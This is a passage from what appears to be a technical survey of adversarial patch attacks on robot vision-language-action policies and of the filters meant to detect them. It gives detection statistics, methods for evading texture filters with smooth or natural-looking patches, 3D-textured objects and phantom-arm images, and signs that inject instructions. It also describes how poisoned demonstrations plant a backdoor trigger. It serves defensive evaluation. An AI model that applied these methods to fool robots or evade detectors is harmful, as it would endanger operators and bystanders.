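| 0.985 | Best mean (EDPA, π0) | 77% |
| 0.95 | Mean for UADA, OpenVLA | 50% |
| 0.83 | Worst suite for UADA, OpenVLA | 16% |
| 0.754 | Worst suite for VLA-Hijack, π0 | 9% |

If scores follow bell curves, a filter with an AUROC of 0.95 would miss half of the attacked frames while flagging 1% of the clean ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so Jedi's actual detection rates could be higher or lower.

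### Alarms per hour

A robot that processes five images a second processes 18,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. Five images a second is realistic for OpenVLA. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per control step on their hardware, or just under four steps a second, which would give 136 false alarms an hour.

| False alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour at 5 frames a second |
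|---|---|
| 5% | 900 |
| 1% | 180 |
| 0.1% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 0.0007% | About one per eight-hour shift |

Newer policies that predict a block of actions from each image need fewer images, so a filter with the same false-alarm rate per image would raise fewer false alarms per hour. It would also have fewer chances to catch a patch.

### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

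p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a patch is in view for one minute in 100 hours of work. At five frames per second, that is 300 frames out of 1.8 million, or one in 6,000. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 270 of the frames with a patch and 17,997 of the clean ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged frames would contain a patch.

Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly helps. The detector would flag 300 attacked frames instead of 270, and the share of alarms that are real would rise to 1.6%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the false alarms to 180 and raise that share to 60%. For a robot that rarely meets a patch, reducing false alarms does far more to make an alarm believable than catching the few attacked frames the detector misses.

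The one minute in 100 hours is invented, since nobody has published how often robots in service encounter patches. If patches are rarer than that, a smaller share of alarms will be real. A person who has checked dozens of harmless tablecloths is likely to take the next alarm less seriously, even if it is real.

### Several flagged frames in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a 1% rate per frame would produce three in a row about once in a million frames, or once every 56 hours at five frames a second.

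But false alarms cluster, because a cereal box that the filter flags now will probably still be there a fifth of a second later. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but the chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame is 90%. The 180 flagged frames an hour then arrive in about 18 runs, averaging ten frames each. Requiring three flagged frames in a row removes only the runs of one or two frames, leaving 14 to 15 alarms an hour. That is about 800 times as many as there would be if false alarms were independent from frame to frame.

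Requiring more flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms only slowly. In this example, getting below one false alarm an hour would take 29 consecutive flagged frames, or nearly six seconds, and the arm keeps moving during that time. In the attempts that Tae and Lee traced, the attacked gripper closed within the first seven control steps.

The rule filters out brief disturbances such as camera noise or a passing reflection, but it can't separate a patch from a patterned cloth, because both stay in view. If the cloth lies on the table all day, the filter may flag it all day, however many frames the rule requires.

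### How many clean frames a test needs

A detector that raises no alarm on 280 clean frames could still have a false alarm rate well above zero. If the true rate is f and the frames are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm is (1 − f)²⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1.1%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.1%. At five frames a second, that rate would mean about 190 false alarms an hour.

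The frames in the robot test also aren't independent, since seven come from each attempt. In the worst case, the filter would flag either all seven frames from an attempt or none, and the 280 frames would carry no more information than 40 independent ones. A result with no false alarms would then rule out only false-alarm rates above about 7%. The true limit lies between that figure and the limit for 280 independent frames. Pooling all four suites would give 1,120 clean frames, which still isn't enough to establish a rate of 0.01%. That would take about 30,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms.

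For a working robot, counting interruptions over time is simpler, with each run of flagged frames treated as one interruption. If interruptions occur independently, three hours of clean operation without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one an hour. Showing that the rate is below one per eight-hour shift would take 24 hours without an interruption. The recording would have to include the packaging, fabrics and lighting found in the robot's normal work, because three hours in front of the same bare table would mostly repeat the same frame.

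## Tests against attackers who know the filter

Tests on fixed patches measure how well a filter works against attackers who don't know about it. Operators can't assume attackers will be unaware of the filter, because the code for Segment and Complete, Jedi and Adversarial Spectrum Defense is public. Zhang and colleagues found no official code for Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), so they rebuilt the filter from its published description, and an attacker could do the same. Measuring how hard a filter is to evade therefore requires attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works.

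### How a filter can look stronger than it is

Most attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Some filters block this information, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a filter gives a patch a suspicion score of 0.8 and raises the alarm at any score above 0.5. A small change to one pixel lowers the score to 0.799, but the alarm stays on, so the alarm's gradient is zero. A patch with a score of 0.4 may well exist, but an attacker who relies only on the alarm has no gradient to follow towards it.

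Testers can attack a filter that has an abrupt step by treating that step as smooth when they calculate gradients. A poor approximation weakens the attack and makes the filter look better than it is. Chiang and colleagues point out that accuracy measured under one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and that the true value can be far lower. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a filter unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed.

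### Local Gradient Smoothing

Chiang and colleagues published an early demonstration in 2020. They tested LGS and Digital Watermarking, a filter that covers regions where the classifier's output is unusually sensitive to the pixels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs:

| Patch width | LGS, fixed | LGS, informed | Watermarking, fixed | Watermarking, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
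| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The inventors of LGS claimed that it resisted a standard method for attacking defences that block gradients. Chiang and colleagues found that the filter's windowing and threshold steps do block gradients, but the step that darkens the image lets enough information through for the attack to work. The attack succeeded even though they restricted the attacker to the corners of the photograph, so even a fairly weak attacker who knows the filter could defeat it.

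In another respect, the test favoured the attacker, who could make a new patch for every photograph, whereas a printed patch has to work in many images. However, Zhang and colleagues later attacked LGS with a single patch meant for all images, and LGS still gave no protection. Under attack, an ordinary object detector found people with an average precision of 24.8% with LGS and 37.0% without it. The filter may have damaged the images of the people, or the attack may have worked better in the run with LGS.

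Liu, Levine and colleagues got similar results in tests on COCO photographs. With patches 100 pixels wide, LGS raised the detector's mean average precision from 14.4% to 35.2% when the patch was fixed, but only to 15.9% when the attacker knew about the filter. Three research groups agree on this, so there is little reason to rely on LGS against an attacker who knows about it.

### Wavelet residuals and the choice of position

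Arvinte and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of their wavelet filter, including the detector's weights and the denoiser's settings. The attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label without triggering the detector. On average, 32% of attempts succeeded.

The result was much worse when the attacker could choose the best of 40 positions. The attack then succeeded on 87.8% of the 256 images, according to the table of results, though the paper's text gives the figure as "close to 100%". Arvinte and colleagues note that they tried only 40 of 676 possible positions and that a full search would probably succeed on every image, which is plausible but untested.

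They count it in the filter's favour that the average success rate was lower than for an attacker who didn't know about the filter. That attacker fooled the classifier in 46.3% of attempts, but this figure includes attempts the filter would have detected. The filter's detection accuracy on those patches was 98.55%, so fewer than 1% of attempts would have got past both. By this estimate, knowing about the filter raised the attacker's success rate from under 1% to 32%. The filter still helped, since 32% is lower than 46.3%, but far less than the tests on fixed patches suggested.

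The attacker did worse in another test, where they knew the filter's training data and the labels it had produced during training, but not its weights. They trained a substitute filter and made patches that got past it. All of these patches fooled the classifier, but only 15% also got past the real filter. Retraining a published filter and keeping the new weights secret may therefore give an operator some protection, although an attacker with a better substitute might get more patches through.

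The informed attacker left about 12% of images safe at every position, while the attacker who only moved the patch around left 8% safe at the filter's default setting. Knowing the filter should not weaken an attack, so the informed attacker probably did worse because they needed a particular wrong label, which is harder to get than the arbitrary wrong label the other attacker needed.

These worst-case figures don't transfer directly to a robot. As the arm moves, the same printed patch appears at many positions and sizes, so the filter may miss it in one frame and detect it in the next. But the attacker might need only a few frames. In the attempts Tae and Lee traced, the gripper had closed within seven control steps.

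### Conflicting results on Segment and Complete

Liu, Levine and colleagues report that their filter loses very little against an informed attacker. The table gives the detector's mean average precision on COCO, where it scored 49.0% without a patch:

| Patch width | No filter | Filter, fixed patch | Filter, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pixels | 19.8% | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| 100 pixels | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
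| 125 pixels | 9.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |

The researchers tried hard to break the filter. They let the attacker make a separate patch for each image and location, and they tried several ways of approximating the steps that block gradients. The more elaborate approximations generally produced weaker attacks than a simple one, so they used the simple one for the main results. Results like these can therefore depend heavily on which approximation the tester chooses.

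Most of the robustness came from training the network on patches optimised to fool it. With neither that training nor the step that completes the patch's shape, the informed attacker reduced precision to 18.7% for patches 100 pixels wide. With the training alone, precision was 40.5%. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, trained a filter for face recognition only on ready-made patches. They similarly found that an informed attack exposed a "critical vulnerability" when nothing else protected the system.

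*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reached the opposite conclusion about Segment and Complete, calling it easily bypassed. The two tests used different patches. The later one used patches meant to hide people in many photographs, and its standard method for generating them favours smooth patterns. Some of these patches defeated the published filter even though they were made without knowledge of it, as the 4.2% precision against AdvCloak showed.

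Zhang and colleagues provide a third test. They ran informed attacks on several filters with an ordinary detector and with an adversarially trained one. The patch is a square placed on each person, and the texture is a repeating pattern that covers the clothing. The figures are average precision in finding people:

| Filter | Ordinary detector, patch | Ordinary detector, texture | Adversarially trained, patch | Adversarially trained, texture |
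|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 0.2% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| LGS | 24.8% | 3.9% | 63.3% | 44.6% |
| Segment and Complete | 57.7% | 0.3% | 55.5% | 26.1% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 72.0% | 28.6% |
| NAPGuard | 47.0% | 2.2% | 82.1% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial Spectrum Defense | 58.8% | 15.9% | 88.0% | 70.1% |

Segment and Complete helped the ordinary detector against the patch but not the adversarially trained one, whose precision was the same to two decimal places with and without the filter. The filter probably didn't cover any of the patches in that test. It failed even though Zhang and colleagues used a crude attack, which ignored the filter's effect on the image when calculating gradients and so couldn't directly optimize the patch to fool the patch-finding network.

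The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Segment and Complete is robust to informed attacks that produce patches like those in its training set. The tests in *RADAP* support this, even with fixed patches. With Segment and Complete, a face recognition model identified 90.7% of faces correctly when the patch was a sticker, but only 30.8% when it was shaped like a pair of glasses and 21.8% when it had an irregular outline. The filter's inventors had found that it coped with circles, ellipses and rectangles, so the problem may be limited to thin or broken-up shapes, but an attacker can choose to use those.

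### PAD and Jedi: robust or just hard to attack?

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found PAD, Jedi and Zmask more resistant to informed attacks than most of the other filters. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activity inside the vision model rather than for texture. The paper gives one explanation for PAD's resistance and a very different one for that of Jedi and Zmask.

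PAD stayed largely unaffected, according to the comparison, because it uses a large segmentation model and differences in meaning between image regions, which make gradients difficult to optimise. This resembles gradient masking, so a patch that gets past PAD may exist even though the testers didn't find one. An attack that doesn't need gradients from the segmentation model could help show whether one does.

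PAD's slowness may also have protected it. It took about 30 seconds per image in the same comparison, so 2,000 rounds of optimisation with one image per round would take almost 17 hours. That is inconvenient for researchers testing many filters, but a determined attacker could wait. PAD is also too slow for a robot that has to act several times a second.

The comparison's explanation for DIFFender, a filter built on an image-generating model, is similar. The model's randomness makes the attack harder to train. But attackers already average over random camera angles and lighting, and they could average over a filter's randomness in the same way, though this would take more computation.

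If the explanation for Jedi and Zmask is correct, their robustness is real. Jedi looks for high entropy, and according to the comparison, an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy also weakens the patch. Zhang and colleagues' results for square patches are consistent with this. Jedi raised the ordinary detector's precision from 37.0% to 64.4%, while their own filter, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, reached 58.8%. However, they tested Jedi with the same crude attack they used on Segment and Complete, but designed three special attacks for their own filter and reported its worst result, so Jedi may have scored higher only because its test was easier.

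Jedi did badly against informed attacks when the pattern covered all the clothing. In videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, made without regard to the filter, the ordinary detector's precision with Jedi was 80.4% for an unrestricted pattern and 92.9% for camouflage colours. In computer-rendered images with informed attacks, precision was 2.3% and 0.7% respectively. Some of the difference must come from comparing videos with rendered images, but even a crude informed attack left almost no protection.

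### Adversarial Spectrum Defense with a hardened detector

Zhang and colleagues' special attacks on their own filter took different approaches. One used gradients through the filter and the detector together. Another added a penalty for detail in the wavelet bands, and a third kept the patch's contrast too low for the filter to flag. The table gives average precision with a square patch on each person:

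| Attack | Filter with ordinary detector | Filter with adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 83.8% | 93.2% |
| Gradients through the filter | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on wavelet detail | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Low contrast | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Of the three informed attacks, the low-contrast one was the most effective against the filter with an ordinary detector and the least effective against the filter with an adversarially trained detector. This supports the reasoning behind the design, which is that a patch faint enough to get past the filter is usually too weak to fool a detector trained on faint attacks. The adversarially trained detector scored only 55.5% without the filter, and neither part alone comes close to the 88.0% they reach together.

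Precision was lower for other patterns. Against informed attacks, the combination scored 62.0% with a larger patch on a T-shirt, 70.1% with the repeating texture and 54.6% with camouflage clothing. Including the square patch, the average was 68.7%, almost 22 percentage points above the best of the other defences. With FCOS, a detector of a different design, the average fell to 56.2%, and precision with camouflage clothing was only 31.8%. These results are good compared with those of other filters, but an attacker would still often succeed.

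The 88.0% score also depends on processing each image four times and merging the detector's outputs, which a robot policy can't easily do. The version that processes each image once scored 78.9%, which is more relevant to a robot but still assumes that the robot's policy is as well hardened as the detector.

### Do smoother patches attack less well?

The best argument for texture filters is that an attacker has to make a patch smoother or fainter to get past one, which should leave the patch less able to mislead the vision model. Arvinte and colleagues explain this by how many values the attacker can choose independently. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 7,500 values to adjust. If each block of 5 × 5 pixels has to be a single colour to make the patch smooth enough, only 300 remain.

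Some measurements suggest that a filter limits even attackers who know about it. Arvinte and colleagues' informed attacker succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 46% for an attacker facing no filter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an unrestricted patch lowered the ordinary detector's precision by 59 percentage points when there was no filter. The low-contrast patch that got past their filter lowered it by about 38 points, a little under two thirds as much, so it was weaker but still dangerous.

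LGS, which penalises sharp changes most directly, provided almost no protection once the attacker took it into account. Large patterns can also make up for low contrast. Used alone, Zhang and colleagues' filter had a precision of only 15.9% with the repeating texture and 4.7% with camouflage clothing. A printed cloth or mat on the robot's table might give an attacker the same advantage over a small sticker. *IAP* (2025) reports high success rates for hard-to-see patches against six defences, including Jedi and Segment and Complete.

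Making the filter stricter to stop informed attacks soon harms detection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the adversarially trained detector, precision under informed attack fell from 88.0% at their chosen filter threshold of 0.17 to 82.0% at 0.10 and 71.2% at 0.05. At low thresholds, the filter probably blurs too much of the people the detector is meant to find. Informed patches also become harder to tell from ordinary objects. Arvinte and colleagues noticed that the patches that got past their filter had smoother textures and colours and looked almost natural.

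Evading the filter does weaken the patch, but how much this hinders the attacker depends on how much strength the patch can lose and still fool the detector. The filter worked much better with a hardened detector because a weakened patch could no longer fool that detector.

### What this means for robot policies

Almost every optimised patch made OpenVLA fail nearly every task, so a patch could lose much of its effect and still be dangerous. Xu and colleagues' retrained visual encoder would reduce that margin, but with it OpenVLA still failed two in three attempts on average against their own patch.

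For π0, the contrast measurements roughly indicate where the trade-off between evading the filter and keeping the attack strong might begin to matter. Tae and Lee's patch did little when its pixels could differ from grey by up to 5% of the brightness range, but broke nearly every solvable task at 10%. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the pattern inside a patch limited to 5% is too faint to trigger their filter, while one at 10% could trigger it. Whether a patch can get past the filter and still defeat π0 therefore depends on how quickly the attack gains strength between those limits. Tae and Lee didn't design their patch to avoid a filter, so an attacker trying to avoid one might find a better compromise.

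All the informed attacks described here targeted image classifiers, object detectors or face recognition. Wang, Li and Xu tested Jedi and LGS on robot frames, but only with fixed patches. We don't yet know how well any texture filter would protect a robot policy from an informed attacker. A useful test would run the policy and the filter together in a closed loop, with the alarm threshold set on the robot's ordinary work, and count how often the robot makes a harmful movement before the alarm. Measuring the success rate per image wouldn't be enough, because the robot sees the patch in many frames and an alarm might come too late.

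## Attacks that look ordinary: natural patches, textured objects, signs and backdoor triggers

An attacker who knows about a texture filter can smooth a patch until it gets past the filter. A picture or object with ordinary texture may also get past, even if the attacker has never heard of the filter. Most teams that built such attacks on robots did not test them against a patch detector, so there is more evidence about how well the attacks work than about how easy they are to detect.

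### Patches from an image generator

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, from August 2026, introduces DURA, an attack that makes patches with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture, then uses the model to remove it. At each step, it adjusts the emerging picture to make the robot output a chosen action, such as staying still. It also blends in 20% of the version that would have emerged without the adjustment, which keeps the patch close to the original picture.

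DURA's patches mostly lack the speckle that comes from adjusting every pixel separately, because the diffusion model rarely produces it. To check this, the researchers placed eight patches from each attack in ten LIBERO scenes and measured total variation, the brightness differences between adjacent pixels. DURA's patches were smoother than those from UADA, UPA and TMA, and their borders stood out less from the table.

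With white-box access, DURA made OpenVLA fail every attempt. The black-box results are more informative. The table gives their failure rates in per cent:

| In view | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary picture | 27 | 38 | 26 | 67 | 39.5 |
| DURA patch made with simulated images | 100 | 96 | 68 | 80 | 86.0 |
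| DURA patch made with real recordings | 97 | 70 | 76 | 74 | 79.3 |

The patches should be compared with the ordinary picture, which causes a fair number of failures by itself. In the Long suite it caused failures in 67% of attempts, and the patch made with real recordings added only seven percentage points. If each rate comes from 100 attempts, as in the paper's other trials, that gap could be chance. In the other three suites, the patches clearly caused many more failures than the picture. A black-box version of TMA, which adjusts pixels directly, averaged a 42.3% failure rate with simulated images, hardly more than the ordinary picture. Searching among natural-looking pictures therefore seems to make a black-box attack more effective, as well as hiding the patch.

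DURA also made every attempt fail on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens, whether or not the attacker had access to the model's internals. With the ordinary picture, 20.8% of attempts failed.

By default, the black-box attack uses 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 per patch. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, that would take more than nine hours, and longer if each query covers several images. With 128 queries per update, the failure rate was 49%. An operator who limits how often outsiders can query the model would make this attack harder, but not the white-box one.

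Most of the failures happened because the arm stopped moving. OpenVLA's output matched the attacker's target action in 25% of steps without a patch, 82% with a white-box patch and 67% with a black-box one. In a test on a real Franka arm, the task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the researchers brought a printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. They describe this as a demonstration and give no success counts.

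The defences they tried all alter the whole image. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which discards most fine detail, OpenVLA still failed 90% of attempts and π0-FAST failed all of them. Reducing the number of colours or adding noise left failure rates at 98% to 100%. Without the patch, the models failed 23% and 14% of attempts, but those rates appear to be for images with no defence applied, so the heavy compression may itself have caused some of the failures. Even so, a patch that still works after such compression can't depend much on fine detail.

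The paper reports no test of a patch detector. Jedi might do reasonably well on LIBERO's bare tables but worse on a table with cereal boxes and magazines, where the patch would be one of several printed pictures.

### Earlier natural patches and a detector trained to find them

Attackers wanted inconspicuous patches long before they attacked robots. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) made them with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces a patch while another tries to tell the patched photograph from the original. They built each patch from coarse shapes to fine ones and penalised total variation. They wanted to hide the patches from people, so they evaluated them using maps of where people tend to look and by asking people directly.

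Each of those patches was made for one photograph, to match the background at the spot where the classifier was most sensitive. A robot's camera moves and the scene changes, so a patch that matches one frame will stand out in the next. DURA makes the patch look like a plausible picture in its own right rather than matching the background exactly, so it works in any frame.

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a detector specifically for natural-looking patches. They assembled 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking, and trained YOLOv5, a common object detector, to draw a box around each patch. The table gives average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the patch is at least half of the total area they cover. AdvPatch is a conspicuous patch, and GNAP, DM-NAP and LAP are kinds of natural-looking patches.

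| Detector | AdvPatch | GNAP | DM-NAP | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) | 8.3% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Segment and Complete | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 with ordinary training | 87.8% | 68.0% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| NAPGuard | 97.0% | 88.3% | 98.7% | 86.1% |

The YOLOv5 row is better evidence than the top row that natural-looking patches are harder to detect, because the same detector with the same training lost between 20 and 52 percentage points when the patches looked natural. LGS, in the top row, did almost as badly on the conspicuous patch as on the natural ones. It also marked many harmless areas, and a mask with many such areas converts poorly into boxes.

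NAPGuard recovered most of that loss through a change in training. Wu and colleagues trained the network on two versions of each image, the original and a copy with its fine detail sharpened, and penalised it for responding differently to them. Sharpening makes the surroundings nearly as busy as the patch, so the network can't rely on busyness alone to find the patch. A further step, which blurs selected parts of the image before detection, added only about 0.35 percentage points on the full test set.

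NAPGuard still relies on the assumption that a patch's harmful features lie mainly in its high frequencies. Wu and colleagues found that natural-looking patches resemble clean images more closely in that range than conspicuous patches do, so NAPGuard has a smaller difference to detect. All the patches came from attacks that hide people from object detectors, and the background images were everyday photographs. The paper's main tests don't include an attacker who knows about NAPGuard. When Zhang and colleagues later tested such an attack, NAPGuard gave an ordinary object detector little protection.

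DM-NAP and DURA both use diffusion models, so their patches may share traces that a trained network can find. NAPGuard's high score on DM-NAP therefore makes it promising to test against DURA. But the images contain only three DM-NAP patches, and a network that has learned those three might not recognise a patch meant to stop a robot arm.

### Patterns that cover an object

A flat patch needs a plausible reason to be in the workspace, but an object the robot is supposed to handle already belongs there. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the target object's surface colours but not its shape.

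LIBERO's simulator can draw an object but can't compute how a change in its colours would affect the robot's action. Chen and colleagues therefore drew the object in a second program that can compute this, using the same pose, camera and lighting, and pasted the result into the simulator's picture. They also gave more weight to the moments when the scene changes fastest. In one example, the grasp had a weight of 0.90 and the other stages had weights between 0.20 and 0.37.

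The attack sets a colour at each corner point of the object's 3D mesh and blends the colours in between. The pattern can't contain detail finer than the mesh, so it tends to be smooth. Chen and colleagues chose this method to help the attack transfer between models, but it also removes much of the fine detail that a high-frequency filter detects.

Average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites were:

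| Object's surface | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Random noise | 31.1% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Tex3D, any wrong action | 88.1% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Tex3D, chosen wrong action | 90.5% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

The highest failure rate was 96.7%, for OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, compared with 15.6% for the normal object. When the object was painted plain green, red, yellow or blue, the failure rate in that suite was at most 24.4%, so an unfamiliar colour explains little of the effect.

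The textures also worked fairly well on other models. A texture made for π0 caused failure rates of 49% to 58% on π0.5, depending on the suite. These rates are far higher than Tae and Lee got when they moved their wrist-camera patch from π0 to π0.5.

Chen and colleagues also limited how far each colour could move from the original. Failure rates rose substantially even at the strictest limit, 16 of 255 brightness levels (about 6% of the range). A change that small on a plain-coloured object would stay below the threshold of Zhang and colleagues' filter in every wavelet band, according to their formula.

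Chen and colleagues tested 3D-printed objects on a real Franka arm, which failed 66.8% to 67.6% of the time as they shifted the object's position, compared with 40.8% to 50.8% for a flat patch. In simulation, compression, noise, blurring and colour reduction made almost no difference. The paper reports no detector test. Even if a detector correctly flagged the object, covering the suspicious region would hide what the robot has to grasp.

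Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put the pattern on a separate object, a 6 cm ball that can lie anywhere in the workspace. They attacked two policies with continuous actions, π0 and RDT, each controlling two arms using three cameras. They needed no access to the models' internals. They tried small random changes to the pattern, observed what the robot did, and kept adjusting for about a week of computing time.

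Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered the average success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points. In the harder version, with random lighting and clutter, the success rate fell from roughly a third to about 2%. When only one camera could see the ball, the drop was 14 to 19 points. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0.

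A control trial with a plain ball would strengthen the results, because an extra object on the table can disturb a policy whatever its pattern. The trials with weaker patterns suggest that this isn't the main cause of the drop in success. When Yang and colleagues optimised the pattern only to make the arm's movements shaky, the ball lowered success by 8 to 12 points. A plain ball should lower it by no more than that, unless the weaker pattern somehow helped the robot.

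The paper's attack also included a smoothness penalty. At the strength used, removing the penalty changed the drop in success by no more than a percentage point, though a much stronger penalty did weaken the attack. An attacker can therefore make a patch somewhat smoother without making it less effective, and forcing that much smoothness gives a filter no advantage. The paper reports no test with a patch detector.

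### The phantom robot

Fu and colleagues had already disrupted OpenVLA with an ordinary picture of a robot arm. In November 2026, Wang, Li and Xu tested a similar attack that added a picture of a second arm, which they called a phantom robot, to the camera's view. OpenVLA's success rate, which was between 53% and 78% without the phantom robot, fell to 6% in the Spatial suite, 7% in Object, 2% in Goal and 1% in Long. π0 was somewhat more resistant.

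Several optimised patches, including UADA's, produce features in OpenVLA's encoder that look like a robot arm at the patch's location. The phantom robot produces such features with an actual picture of an arm, so an attacker needs no model, graphics card or queries.

The table gives the AUROC for telling frames with a phantom robot from clean frames, as a mean over the four suites:

| Detector | What it examines | OpenVLA | π0 |
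|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Variety of pixel values | 0.501 | 0.497 |
| LGS | Sharp changes in brightness | 0.502 | 0.543 |
| ARMOR | Unusual concentration of attention | 0.509 | 0.477 |
| Feature Squeezing | Change in output after simplifying the image | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| Deep kNN | Distance from the features of clean images | 0.781 | 0.713 |

Jedi, which had done well on average against every optimised patch, did no better here than a coin toss.

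Tuning a texture filter can't fix this, because the filter scores each region using only the pixels in and around it. If the phantom arm looks like the robot's real arm, their scores have the same distribution, so any threshold flags both equally often. A threshold that catches 90% of phantom arms also flags the real arm 90% of the time, and the real arm is in almost every clean frame.

A filter could do a little better than chance just because the attacked frame shows two arms and the clean frame shows one. Suppose the arms are always the most suspicious things in view, their scores are independent, and the filter takes the highest score in each frame. The attacked frame then has two of the three chances to produce the higher score, so the AUROC would be 2/3. Such a filter would be responding to the number of arms, and would react the same way to a second robot that belongs there. The measured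 values near 0.50 suggest that Jedi and LGS didn't gain even this small advantage, probably because other parts of the scene determined their scores.

Deep kNN did better because it compares the encoder's output for an image with its usual outputs for clean images, and LIBERO images rarely show two arms. But an AUROC of 0.781 is too low to be of much practical use. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for Jedi, it corresponds to catching about 11% of attacked frames at a 1% false alarm rate.

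These results come from simulated images. Glare, a paper edge or the wrong shadows might reveal a printed photograph of an arm. An attacker could avoid those flaws by using a discarded arm or a good plastic model, whose surface would have nothing wrong with it. The arm would not be where the robot's own arm should be, but a filter would need information from outside the image to detect that. Wang, Li and Xu's own detector, which uses the joint readings, had an AUROC of 0.974 on the phantom robot for OpenVLA.

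### Signs that give instructions

An attacker can mislead a robot with the words on a sign. Many vision-language models can read text in images, and a robot built on one might treat a card saying "put the cup on the floor" as part of its instructions. OpenVLA's language model processes the image and the instruction together, so no fixed barrier separates what the operator typed from what the camera saw. Whether a policy would obey the card depends on its training. A policy trained only on demonstrations without signs may ignore it, while a general model that plans the robot's tasks is more likely to follow it.

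Texture filters are little help against such a card. Jedi would tend to let its black print through, and LGS would react just as strongly to the label on a medicine bottle. The dangerous card and a harmless one printed with "put the cup on the shelf" have nearly the same letters in the same ink. To tell them apart, a defence has to read the words and check whether they come from someone allowed to give the robot orders.

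### Backdoor triggers

A patch attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a pattern that makes it fail, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern and changes the model to react to it.

Suppose an attacker adds demonstrations to a robot's training data. In these, a blue mug stands on the table and the arm swings to the left, while in the rest of the data the arm does its task correctly. A model trained on all of it can learn both behaviours, so it works normally until someone puts down a blue mug. An attacker who publishes a trained model for others to download could build in the same behaviour without altering anyone else's data.

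An adversarial patch tends to show traces of the search that produced it, because only certain patterns cause a large enough error in an unaltered model. A backdoor trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it, so it can be anything the model can recognise. Smoothing a patch eventually weakens it, but a smooth, plain mug can be as good a trigger as a checkerboard sticker. A texture filter may catch the sticker, but it will give the mug the same score as any other mug, and the argument about the phantom arm applies again.

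Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor either, unless the trigger happens to be in the scene. A poisoned policy could score 99% on LIBERO and also pass a test with adversarial patches, since neither test contains the mug. But the trigger does nothing to a model without the backdoor, so an operator can reduce the risk of a backdoor attack, though not of a patch attack, by controlling where the model and its training data come from.

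### Which attacks a filter has faced

| Attack | Visible cue | Tested against a texture filter or patch detector? |
|---|---|---|
| DURA patch | A natural-looking picture in the workspace | None reported in the paper, only compression, colour reduction and noise |
| Natural-looking patches against person detectors | A natural-looking picture on or near a person | Yes: average precision of 91% for NAPGuard and about 5% for LGS |
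| Tex3D | Altered colours on the object to be handled | None reported in the paper, only compression, noise, blurring and colour reduction |
| Patterned ball | An extra ball in the workspace | None reported in the paper |
| Phantom robot | A second robot arm | Yes: AUROC of about 0.50 for Jedi and 0.50 to 0.54 for LGS |
| Instruction sign | Readable words | Not part of the test of Jedi and LGS on robot frames |
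| Backdoor trigger | Whatever the attacker chose, possibly an everyday object | Not part of the test of Jedi and LGS on robot frames |

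## Checks that do not depend on texture

A texture filter can't tell a picture of a robot arm from the real one, but a robot can compare the arm in the camera image with its joint sensors, which measure the arm's position without the camera. The robot can also check for movement that doesn't match its commands, signs of a patch in the model's internal computations, or actions that change when part of the image is covered. None of these checks is designed to rely on texture, so making a patch smoother doesn't necessarily defeat them.

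### Comparing the image with the joint sensors

Wang, Li and Xu noticed that patches which work across many tasks disturb the features that represent the robot itself, either by creating arm-like features in the wrong place or by suppressing those of the real arm. But a patch can't change the joint readings. In November 2026 they published a check that uses those readings to work out where the arm should appear:

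1. Take points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model.
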